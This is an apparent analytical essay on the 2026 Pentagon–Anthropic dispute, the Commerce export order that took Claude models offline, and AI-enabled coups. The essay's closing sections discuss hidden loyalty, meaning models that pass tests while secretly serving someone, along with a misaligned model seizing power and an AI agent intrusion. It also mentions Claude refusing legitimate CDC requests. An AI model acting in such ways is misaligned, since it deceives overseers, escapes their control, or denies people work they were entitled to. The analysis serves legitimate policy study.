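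OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The Strategist's *Pentagon–Anthropic brawl demands rethink of AI industry* points out that OpenAI claimed the same safeguards the Pentagon had just rejected. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's version "safety theater", though he had reason to disparage a rival that was taking over his customer. By 4 March OpenAI was renegotiating its terms. If the Pentagon gave OpenAI limits as firm as the ones Anthropic wanted, it must have objected to Anthropic for some other reason. But if OpenAI's safeguards only restate existing law, they are compatible with "all lawful uses" and let the company refuse only what is already illegal.

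### Why two courts disagreed

Because Hegseth used two laws, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that challenges under the broader law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The two laws are worded similarly, but the differences mattered.

| | Lin's court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defense procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
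| Who must pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do to a system | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it |
| Decision | Designation unlawful (27 August 2026) | Designation lawful, by 2 to 1 (25 September 2026) |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |

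Lin found that Anthropic was not an adversary and that the designation was retaliation, which the First Amendment forbids. In a retaliation case, the company must first show that its speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government must then show that it would have done the same anyway, and Lin concluded that it could not. Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years while officials praised its work, and nobody raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government had also dropped its main technical claim, that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, and relied instead on a lack of "trust". It said it would fear hidden changes to the model whatever the contract said, so signing would not have removed the supposed risk.

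Lin also held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the government punished it. She blocked the designation, Trump's government-wide ban, and Hegseth's order to contractors. She repeated that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, and did not order it to buy Claude.

The D.C. Circuit's decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training restrictions into it, because the training changes how the product works. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas took seriously the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" mid-operation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court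 upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The law also requires the government to consider less drastic measures, and Anthropic's lawyer had argued that the Pentagon could simply stop buying from the company, as Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported. The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" and doubted that the label had done much harm, because Anthropic's reported valuation had since passed $900 billion.

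Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'* reported that she had used that phrase for the designation at the hearing in May. She argued that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and should mean something hostile too, because otherwise the government could designate any contractor that enforces a lawful restriction in good faith. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, written for government contractors, goes further and suggests that a software company might now be a supply chain risk if it can cut off a customer for not paying its bill. The vote did not follow party lines exactly. Trump nominated Katsas and Rao, and George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, nominated Henderson.

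The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The laws' different wording explains why the same conduct could satisfy one and not the other, but not why the courts disagreed about motive. The D.C. Circuit pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without punishment and that the Pentagon had gone on negotiating, and concluded that Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract led to the designation. Lin thought the continued negotiations showed that officials had never believed Anthropic was dangerous and instead wanted to make an example of it. Her explanation fits the evidence better, because a customer that dislikes a supplier's terms has no need to forbid other companies to deal with that supplier. But she was also reviewing posts by Trump and Hegseth, which went further than the formal designation, the only action the D.C. Circuit reviewed.

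On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had stretched a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to cover every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would grant it, since it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government had appealed an earlier injunction by Lin, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

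For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but other agencies can still use it. The government has been inconsistent throughout. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using Claude Mythos in April. In June the administration used export controls to force Anthropic's best models offline for a time.

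### The case for elected government

Sam Altman made the best-known argument for the government's side in posts on X around the start of March. He asked whether people would rather give more power over advanced AI to an elected government or to "unelected private companies", and chose the government. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) quotes him as fearing a world where AI companies "act like they have more power than the government". The argument served his interests, since OpenAI had just won the Pentagon's business, but it still deserves an answer.

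People disagree about when an army may kill and whom a government may watch. Voters can remove a president or a member of Congress who decides these questions badly, but the soldiers and civilians affected by Amodei's limits didn't elect him and can't vote him out. Most of them aren't Anthropic shareholders or customers either. Congress has already decided which military actions are lawful, so a company that adds prohibitions is changing the rules without a vote. The company may have excellent reasons, but people who disagree with it usually think the same of their own, and elections exist partly to settle such disagreements without having to decide who is wisest.

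There is also a practical argument that an army needs to know its equipment will work whenever the law allows its use. Joel Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects to the "operational uncertainty" that results when a key supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, accepts that a company may criticize the government and turn down its business.

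A minor incident in 2025 gives this worry some basis. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked to fix the problem, and nothing suggests that the agency suspected bad intentions. But for a while, Anthropic's judgment about what was too dangerous for the general public limited the work of public health officials.

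### The case for letting a supplier refuse

Altman's argument shows that governments should outrank companies, but not that every company must sell whatever a government wants to buy. A printer who turns down an army contract takes no power from voters, because the army can find another printer. Amodei acknowledged that the military makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers.

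Amodei argues that legal limits on surveillance can weaken without anyone changing the law. Suppose the law lets officials gather public information about people, and an analyst needs an hour to turn one person's information into a useful profile. At 2,000 working hours a year, profiling ten million people would take 5,000 analysts a year. Few agencies could spare them, so the labor required protects most people's privacy even where the law does not. An AI system that does the work in seconds removes that protection. Mass profiling would be a lawful use of AI, even though Congress had never voted for it.

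This argument justifies a limit until Congress considers the question. It is a weaker reason for a permanent limit, because Congress might decide to allow the profiling. Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons is also a weaker reason for a permanent limit, because it rests on Claude's present reliability. The company knows that reliability better than anyone, but its objection would be much weaker if tests showed that a later model made fewer mistakes than soldiers do.

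Elected governments also break the law, and Lin found that this one did so in this dispute. A promise to stick to lawful uses is only as reliable as the check on it. In classified work, officials are the first to judge what is lawful, and the people affected may never find out. Even with expensive lawyers and public posts to quote, Anthropic needed a month to win temporary protection from Lin and six months to win a final judgment.

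Altman concedes more of this than his general statements suggest. He promised that OpenAI would not carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution", and he called the treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent". If Altman would refuse a use that Congress had approved because of his own reading of the Constitution, he is claiming the same right as Amodei.

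### Refusing to sell and governing

Altman's argument is much stronger against a company that governs than against one that declines to sell. When a company states a general limit before the sale, the customer can accept it or go elsewhere, but a company that approves or rejects particular operations is taking part in them.

Most of Anthropic's conduct was of the first kind. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes Amodei as saying that the two exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". But Michael told the court about two episodes that look more like governing. An Anthropic executive asked one of the department's software vendors about Claude's use in an operation, though Amodei later confirmed the company had no objection. At a meeting in December 2025, according to Michael, Anthropic's leaders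 said the department would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits.

The phone call is the more troubling of the two, because a commander who has to call a company during an attack gives that company a say in the attack. Anthropic probably meant the call as flexibility, but a flat ban, though less accommodating, would have given the company less power.

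A buyer can read the limits in a contract, but may learn of a limit trained into the model only when the model refuses. The Pentagon can fairly demand a list of trained limits before it buys, and the department and its cloud providers already test each Claude model before approving it for use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the D.C. Circuit relied partly on Anthropic's control over training and on past refusals. Disclosure and testing would address both concerns more directly than a blacklist.

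The government can stop buying from a company, as any customer can, but it can also forbid third parties to deal with that company, which no other customer can do. Lin's order treats such a ban as an exercise of sovereign power that calls for stricter review. Forcing Anthropic to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act would also have been an exercise of sovereign power, though under a law that Congress passed for emergencies.

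### What a majority has actually decided

Altman uses "the government" to mean voters, Congress, the president and the president's appointees, who do not have equal authority. Hegseth was not elected either. His January memo required AI contracts to allow any lawful use, and Congress never voted on that rule. Lin found that section 3252 gave him no power to shut Anthropic out of other agencies or to make every defense contractor drop it. To the extent that he exceeded that authority, he was overruling the majority's representatives in Congress as well as Anthropic.

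The Pentagon can answer that no government could work if every decision needed a vote. Congress passes general laws and leaves officials to apply them, and the D.C. Circuit read the 2018 law as giving Hegseth this power. However, Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words describe different threats. It is also hard to believe that members who voted for a supply chain security law in 2018 thought they were deciding who sets the terms on which the army uses AI.

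A new law would settle the question with far more authority. Congress could forbid suppliers from restricting lawful military uses, or it could write Anthropic's two limits into law. A company that objected to the first kind of law could still refuse to sell, but it could no longer say that the public had not decided the question.

### If the other side held the power

Hegseth's position would give the same power to a president its supporters distrust. On the D.C. Circuit's reading, that president's defense secretary could blacklist Elon Musk's xAI because of the values it trains into its model, Grok. The secretary could also insist on using Grok for anything the department's own lawyers called lawful, which might include compiling profiles of gun owners or churchgoers. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* points out that OpenAI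 operates in most countries, so if elected governments outrank companies, it would have to defer to the Canadian government as well as the U.S. government, even when the two disagree.

Many of Anthropic's supporters would call it blackmail if Musk refused to let investigators use Grok in a case against his own company SpaceX, or if another developer refused to help defend a country whose cause they support. So they can't defend Anthropic merely by saying that suppliers may refuse. They can defend limits that a company states in advance, that don't protect its own interests, and that leave the customer free to go elsewhere. Musk's refusal would fail that test because it would protect his own company. The refusal to help defend a country might pass, in which case Anthropic's supporters would have to accept it.

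The customer's freedom to go elsewhere is the weakest part of this defense. Hegseth said he had plenty of other suppliers, yet the Pentagon was still negotiating with Anthropic after blacklisting it. If one company's model were far ahead of all the others, that company's refusal would come close to a veto. The Strategist accepts the Pentagon's position for specific uses under civilian oversight, but predicts it will fail once AI is part of all security and civil life. Congress would then have a much stronger claim to set the terms, and more reason to restrain the officials who used the model, since the most capable model would probably also be the best tool for surveillance.

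## How governments control AI without passing a law

The government can also control frontier models that it is not buying. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control powers granted by Congress to take Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 off the market with a letter. Anthropic had released both three days earlier, and they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards meant to block hacking tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations for defensive security work.

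### The order of 12 June

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it now needs a license for particular exports. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. The letter to Anthropic was far broader. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company to get a license before giving either model to any foreign person, anywhere in the world, "until further notice". He threatened criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

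A foreign person here means anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to such a person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to a Canadian on a work visa at Anthropic's San Francisco office as well as to a customer in Toronto. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, and serving one foreigner could have been a crime, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. One software developer, who was running a script to test his connection every minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time, less than five hours after the letter arrived (Willison, 2026).

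Officials may have wanted that result. Earlier the same day, they had given Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government was trying to block Fable 5 for everyone and knew that a rule about foreigners would achieve that.

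The legal basis was doubtful. Lutnick cited one provision on emerging technologies essential to national security and another on military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had ever supported a worldwide ban of this kind. It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export, since a customer abroad sends a prompt and receives an answer while the weights stay on the company's servers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote access to software falls outside export controls.

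*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) is more sympathetic to the government. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, so a model's answer that helped someone build a cyberweapon might be covered. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves and never identified any such answers.

Lutnick eased the order in two steps. On 26 June he let named organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a license. Fable 5 stayed restricted, and he reserved the right to change the list of organizations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security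 risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if "circumstances change" or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) found that Lutnick's letter gave no criteria for reimposing them and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

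### Security or politics

The government's stated reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate trigger was a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) for Fable 5, found by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. White House adviser David Sacks said officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly issued the order after he refused.

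Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed nothing dangerous. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find flaws in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use a flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who also thought the government had overreacted. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked officials to lift the order.

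Those who suspect a political motive point to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk three months earlier. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and Sacks had previously called Anthropic "woke". The Commerce Department also took no action against OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although Anthropic found that the model could do everything described in Amazon's report. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026) relays a claim that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, but nobody has produced evidence for it.

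The best evidence that officials had a real security concern predates the jailbreak. They had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations that would receive Mythos. The company then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. According to Herrera and Nolan, the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Two weeks after the order, the administration also restrained OpenAI, with which it had no comparable feud.

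Officials therefore probably feared what Mythos could do in the wrong hands. That fear does not justify their order, because a worry about one Korean company justifies only cutting off that company, which Anthropic had reportedly done when asked. Hostility toward Anthropic may explain why officials gave it so little time. They also reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, considers such safeguards unattainable at present. If every model fails a standard, officials can choose which company to punish.

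### Requests instead of orders

The administration restrained OpenAI without issuing an order. In late June, two White House offices asked the company to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6. This was the first time the US government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI began with about 20 partners, and Altman told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). Government testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examined the model while OpenAI's experts waited in Washington to answer questions. By 8 July the company had permission for a wide release, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

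OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but did not want the arrangement to become the "long-term default" (Fortune, 2026). It might have agreed to a short preview anyway, since Anthropic had chosen to release Mythos to a small group in April. But when the request became public, Anthropic's best models had been offline for almost two weeks. One person familiar with the June order had told Axios that it was "a de-facto licensing regime", because no company would now defy the White House. The request was also harder to challenge than an order would have been, because OpenAI received no formal decision that it could take to a judge.

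The administration has since made this kind of review routine. On 2 June, ten days before the order against Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, it told agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for examining models before release. R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, notes that the White House cut the planned review period from 90 days to 30 after industry leaders objected. The order expressly rules out requiring a license or official clearance, according to Alston & Bird.

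The White House does not plan to publish the framework. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* reports that officials used it to review OpenAI's Astra model, and that Altman noted the process was voluntary, then added, "But we of course did it." Keeping the test questions secret makes sense, because a developer could train a model to pass them and an attacker could learn from them. Those risks do not apply to the procedure, so the government could disclose which models it reviews and what happens to one that fails.

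### Presidential regulation compared with a statute

*Presidential Regulation*, by the law professors Meyer and Sitaraman (2025), describes a broader shift toward this way of governing. It defines presidential regulation as a president's use of his own constitutional or statutory powers to regulate the economy in ways that Congress did not specifically direct. Its examples include Trump's tariffs and Biden's rules on AI, according to Richard Murphy's review for Jotwell. A president can act faster than an agency because the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to publish a proposed rule and consider comments, does not apply to him. Courts also defer to presidents more than to agencies, especially on foreign affairs.

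Meyer and Sitaraman expect the practice to spread, partly because Congress is deadlocked and the Supreme Court has recently been skeptical of agencies. When judges strike down ambitious agency rules, a president has more reason to use powers that judges review less closely.

The request to OpenAI came from the White House and relied on no statute directed at AI, so it is close to what they describe. The order against Anthropic fits less neatly, because a department issued it under an export law. Ramzanali and Lenhart apply the term to both, and the practical difference is small, since the export law exempts most such decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act. Both actions compare poorly with a well-drafted statute:

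| | A well-drafted statute | The order to Anthropic | The request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Companies can read the rule before they build a model | A 90-minute deadline by telephone, then a letter | A private request shortly before launch |
| Reasons | Officials must state their findings | A general fear of foreign military use, without technical details | A wish to test the model's security first |
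| Equal treatment | One test for every company the law covers | Two models from one company | One model from one company |
| Appeal | A court reviews a written record | A license application or a lawsuit | None, because there was no order |
| Durability | Lasts until it expires or Congress changes it | 18 days, with a right to reimpose it | About two weeks |

Speed is the best argument for the administration's method. If a model could help a hostile intelligence service attack a power grid, officials could not wait for a debate in Congress. They also lifted both restrictions quickly, whereas a mistaken statute can survive for decades. But a statute can include an emergency power, and the need for speed does not explain why Lutnick gave no technical details even after the models were offline.

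A court could in theory have reviewed the order. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn it, but Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which left a judge little to decide. Four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, had already sent Lutnick 12 questions. They asked whether other models had the same abilities, when officials first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and whether the department had followed the public notice process that the export law already requires for emerging technologies. If it had not, part of the problem was that officials ignored an existing statute, and passing another would not be enough to solve it.

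### Higgs and the ratchet

Robert Higgs, a libertarian economic historian, argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government grows in jumps. In a war or a depression, the public demands action and officials take new powers. When the crisis ends, they give up only some of those powers, so the next crisis begins with a larger government. Higgs compared this to a ratchet, which lets a wheel turn in only one direction. He argued that it happens because new agencies and the people they help resist cuts, wartime court rulings remain as precedents, and the public gets used to measures it once thought extreme.

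The law behind the June order supports him. Congress authorized export controls in 1940 as a defense measure, and they continued in various forms after the war. When the main export law lapsed in August 2001, President George W. Bush declared a national emergency to keep the regulations in force. The regulations depended on emergency powers until 2018, when Congress passed the permanent law that Lutnick later used against Anthropic.

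Wartime price controls are a counterexample. During the Second World War, the US government set prices and rationed goods such as meat and gasoline. President Truman lifted most of the remaining price controls in November 1946, days after his party lost control of Congress. These controls affected every household, whereas few voters ever deal with an export license. The law behind the price controls also had an expiry date, so their supporters had to keep winning votes to preserve them.

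The history of AI rules suggests a narrower version of Higgs's claim, that the legal power behind a rule can outlast the rule. In October 2023 President Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that made developers report their largest training runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the Act remained, so Hegseth could threaten Anthropic with it a year later.

The June order followed the same course much faster. The restriction ended after 18 days, under pressure from customers, security experts and foreign politicians who had suddenly learned that Washington could switch off software they relied on. But the authority behind it remains, and R Street warns that any later administration can use it against a company that becomes inconvenient. Courts can sometimes roll back such powers, but only if a case lasts long enough to reach a judgment. The Supreme Court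 did so in February 2026, when it struck down tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers.

### What happens if Congress does nothing

Governments can intervene in AI companies without an AI law, though opponents of such a law often assume they won't. The administration ruled out licensing on 2 June, then demanded a license from Anthropic ten days later. Officials who become alarmed about a model will use whatever powers they have, and without an AI law those are mostly export letters, procurement blacklists and phone calls. Just Security similarly argues that unless the government considers broader safety rules, Commerce may have only private, one-off directives. Refusing to legislate can therefore leave officials with more discretion than a law with clear standards would.

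Controlling AI without a law does not keep companies from influencing the government. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the absence of a regulator itself invites capture, because the June shutdown began with Amazon's private report to a cabinet secretary. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it probably did not intend to damage the company, but a rival with worse motives could make the same kind of report. Rasser wants Congress to create an independent review agency whose orders would lapse unless it confirmed the danger and explained its decision in writing.

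The strongest opponents of legislation answer that a new law would add powers without removing the old ones, so an official could use the new procedure when it was convenient and send an export letter when it was not. One bill that would add such powers, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House in January 2026. It would let Commerce regulate foreign access to controlled technology over the internet. That change alone would fix the main legal weakness of the June order without requiring officials to define a dangerous model.

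Congress could reduce the danger by making a new procedure the only lawful way to block a model, as Anthropic's leaked draft bill tried to do. Courts give weight to such decisions by Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped Truman's seizure of the country's steel mills during the Korean War, partly because Congress had earlier considered and declined to give presidents that power. But presidents do not always obey an exclusive procedure. In 1978 Congress made court-supervised procedures the only lawful route for wiretapping inside the United States for foreign intelligence. After the attacks of September 2001, Bush secretly authorized the National Security Agency to wiretap without court approval, and the public did not find out until December 2005.

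An order that takes a popular model offline is much harder to hide than a wiretap, because customers notice within hours. But officials can more easily keep a request to delay a release secret, since nobody outside the company knows when the model would have come out. Making one procedure the only legal way to control a model would therefore do little about such requests unless the law also required officials to put them in writing and report them to Congress.

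## How control over advanced AI could become permanent power

An official who misuses an export letter can still lose in court or at the next election. But whoever controlled the most capable models could seize power despite courts and elections if they no longer needed other people's cooperation.

### The people who can refuse

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Commanders later testified that he had told them to drag the lawmakers out. The soldiers never did, and 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law. Yoon gave in about six hours after his announcement. He had legal command of the army, but other people had to carry out his orders, and enough of them hesitated.

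Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and used to advise the White House on AI, argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that rulers have always needed soldiers and police to use force, officials to run the state, and workers to pay taxes. He thinks technology could remove this check on their power. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, AI agents the officials, and data centers could bring in the revenue. People might still vote but have little power, because the government would no longer need anything from them.

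Oil states offer a mild precedent. A government that lives on oil revenue needs less from its citizens, though it still needs human soldiers. Many political scientists think this reduced dependence helps autocrats survive, but others dispute the evidence.

Human regimes weaken over time because dictators die, their generals plot against them, and their heirs quarrel. An AI system could follow the same orders for decades, and its owner could copy it into every new drone. The system might still break down or be stolen, so "permanent" power here means power that is very hard to remove.

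### Three routes to a coup

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country, including an established democracy. They describe three dangers:

- **Loyalty to one person.** AI systems take over the work of soldiers and officials and openly obey whoever is in charge, even when the orders are illegal.
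- **Hidden loyalty.** A model behaves normally in tests but secretly serves someone. If it helps to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people have the strongest models to themselves and use them to plan, hack, persuade or design weapons, while their opponents have nothing comparable.

A company head and a head of state would have different opportunities:

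| | Company head | Head of state | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty to one person | Easy inside the company, but an army would have to accept it | Can demand it for the army and civil service | The company builds it and the state installs it |
| Hidden loyalty | Well placed, because the company controls training | Needs helpers among the people who train the model | The state can also keep inspectors away |
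| Exclusive access | Has it before every release | Must demand it or build a model | The state can bar everyone else by order |

An alliance between an AI company and the state is the most dangerous case, because each is normally the main check on the other. It would also be unstable, since a president who relied on an executive's model could never be sure whether it would follow the president's instructions or the executive's.

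A company could also gain this kind of power without plotting to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report by Apollo Research, describes how a government could gradually come to depend on a company's AI for critical operations, giving the company political power that nobody voted to give it. The Pentagon showed hints of this dependence in its dispute with Anthropic, when it kept negotiating with a supplier it had just blacklisted.

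A comment on the online version of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that plotters would have to trust AI with the takeover and could not easily use people to control it, so a misaligned model could seize power for itself. This serious risk ought to deter careful plotters, but not everyone who wants absolute power is careful.

### Whether the winner could govern the world

The same reasoning applies between countries. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note by an institute that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. The argument has five steps:

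1. Developers manage to align AGI, so that it does what its controllers want.
2. The project's governing board has the final say over how the AGI behaves.
3. AI improves AI so quickly that the project soon has superintelligence while everybody else is far behind.
4. The project uses this lead to automate the economy, build an army and disarm other powers before they can stop it.
5. The project then decides what happens to the world. It may choose to give power away, but that is its own choice.

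The assumption about alignment is doubtful, given how models behaved in 2026. But if it is false, an AI system may take control instead of a human. The assumption about the board is also weak. OpenAI's board had full authority over Altman in 2023 and still lost to him. Forethought accepts that a chief executive might outwit or ignore a board, so the argument requires only that someone be in control.

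How far the leader pulls ahead depends on the kind of growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that if growth keeps accelerating, a small proportional lead widens even when everyone follows the same growth path. Suppose one project is three months ahead of another. If both double their capability every 12 months, the leader stays 19% ahead. But if the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader is twice as capable as the other project after 21 months and nearly five times as capable about two months later. The leader could then secure scarce minerals or the best sites for power stations before others understood their value.

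No published measurement shows growth like that. METR found that Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before, which is far from a doubling time that keeps halving. Anthropic's rivals may have sped up too. Theft of model weights would also shrink a lead. The 80,000 Hours podcast transcript *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* says it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies.

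The most doubtful step is disarming everyone else. Nuclear submarines are hard to find, robot factories take time to build, and the chip supply runs through several countries that could cut it off. Forethought itself says that other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts for chipmaking, unless the leader shared its model. A superintelligence might overcome these obstacles in a way nobody can now foresee, but that possibility only makes the claim hard to refute and doesn't support it.

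A scenario that depends on several uncertain steps is less likely than it sounds. For illustration, someone who gave alignment a 60% chance, effective control 80%, a decisive lead 30% and successful disarmament 20%, each assuming the steps before it, would put the whole scenario at about 3%. That would still be a very high chance of a permanent world dictatorship.

If the risk is real, Forethought would prefer a temporary project run by a coalition of democracies, with fixed voting shares so that no country could gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. It cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. The plan would leave out much of humanity. Forethought wants the coalition to give outsiders large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty, but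 it is hard to see what would make those promises credible once the coalition no longer needed anyone's goodwill.

### One government project or several companies

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to make a single US government project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether the government should run one. The president might not need to buy any companies to create such a project. On a literal reading of the Defense Production Act, the government could make companies accept its contracts and direct the supply of chips to its own project, leaving nobody else able to train a frontier model. Whether it could do this without Congress or the courts is disputed.

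A single project would mean fewer chances for a catastrophic accident. If five companies each run an independent 5% risk, the chance that at least one has a catastrophe is about 23%. A single project could also stop without losing ground to a domestic rival. Hastings-Woodhouse would let technical staff as well as leaders call an emergency pause, and would require evidence of safety before each new stage. But *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay posted online in March 2025, warns that state control could turn a commercial race into one between governments that distrust each other. In the race model, such enmity makes everyone less careful, so a single project is clearly safer only if it can also reach an understanding with China.

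The government has a stronger advantage in preventing theft. Hastings-Woodhouse, citing a RAND report, writes that companies may be unable to keep their model weights from a determined foreign state without government help. If several companies hold valuable weights, a thief needs to defeat only the one with the weakest security. However, a single project would put every secret in one place. Soviet spies got past the Manhattan Project's security and helped the Soviet Union copy the American plutonium bomb by 1949. The government could also help guard the weights without taking over the companies.

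Several competing companies offer better protection against a power grab by their own leaders than a single project does. An executive with a secretly loyal model would face other developers whose models might expose or counter it, while the head of a single project would face no comparable rival. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress create an expert board whose approval new models would require, and also proposes preparing plans for responding to an internal power grab. These precautions are sensible, but the board would do little to restrain a president who could replace its members.

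Outside scrutiny would suffer most if AI development were classified. Hugging Face detected the intrusion by OpenAI's agents, and METR and Redwood Research corrected OpenAI's explanation of it. In a classified project, the victim might never learn who had attacked it, and outside researchers might never see the records. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes internal auditors and a formal channel for dissent, in which a representative argues the case of an employee who stays anonymous. The proposed system for emergencies is modeled on CRITIC, a US system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a warning took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A faster warning would not help, however, if the person receiving it were causing the emergency.

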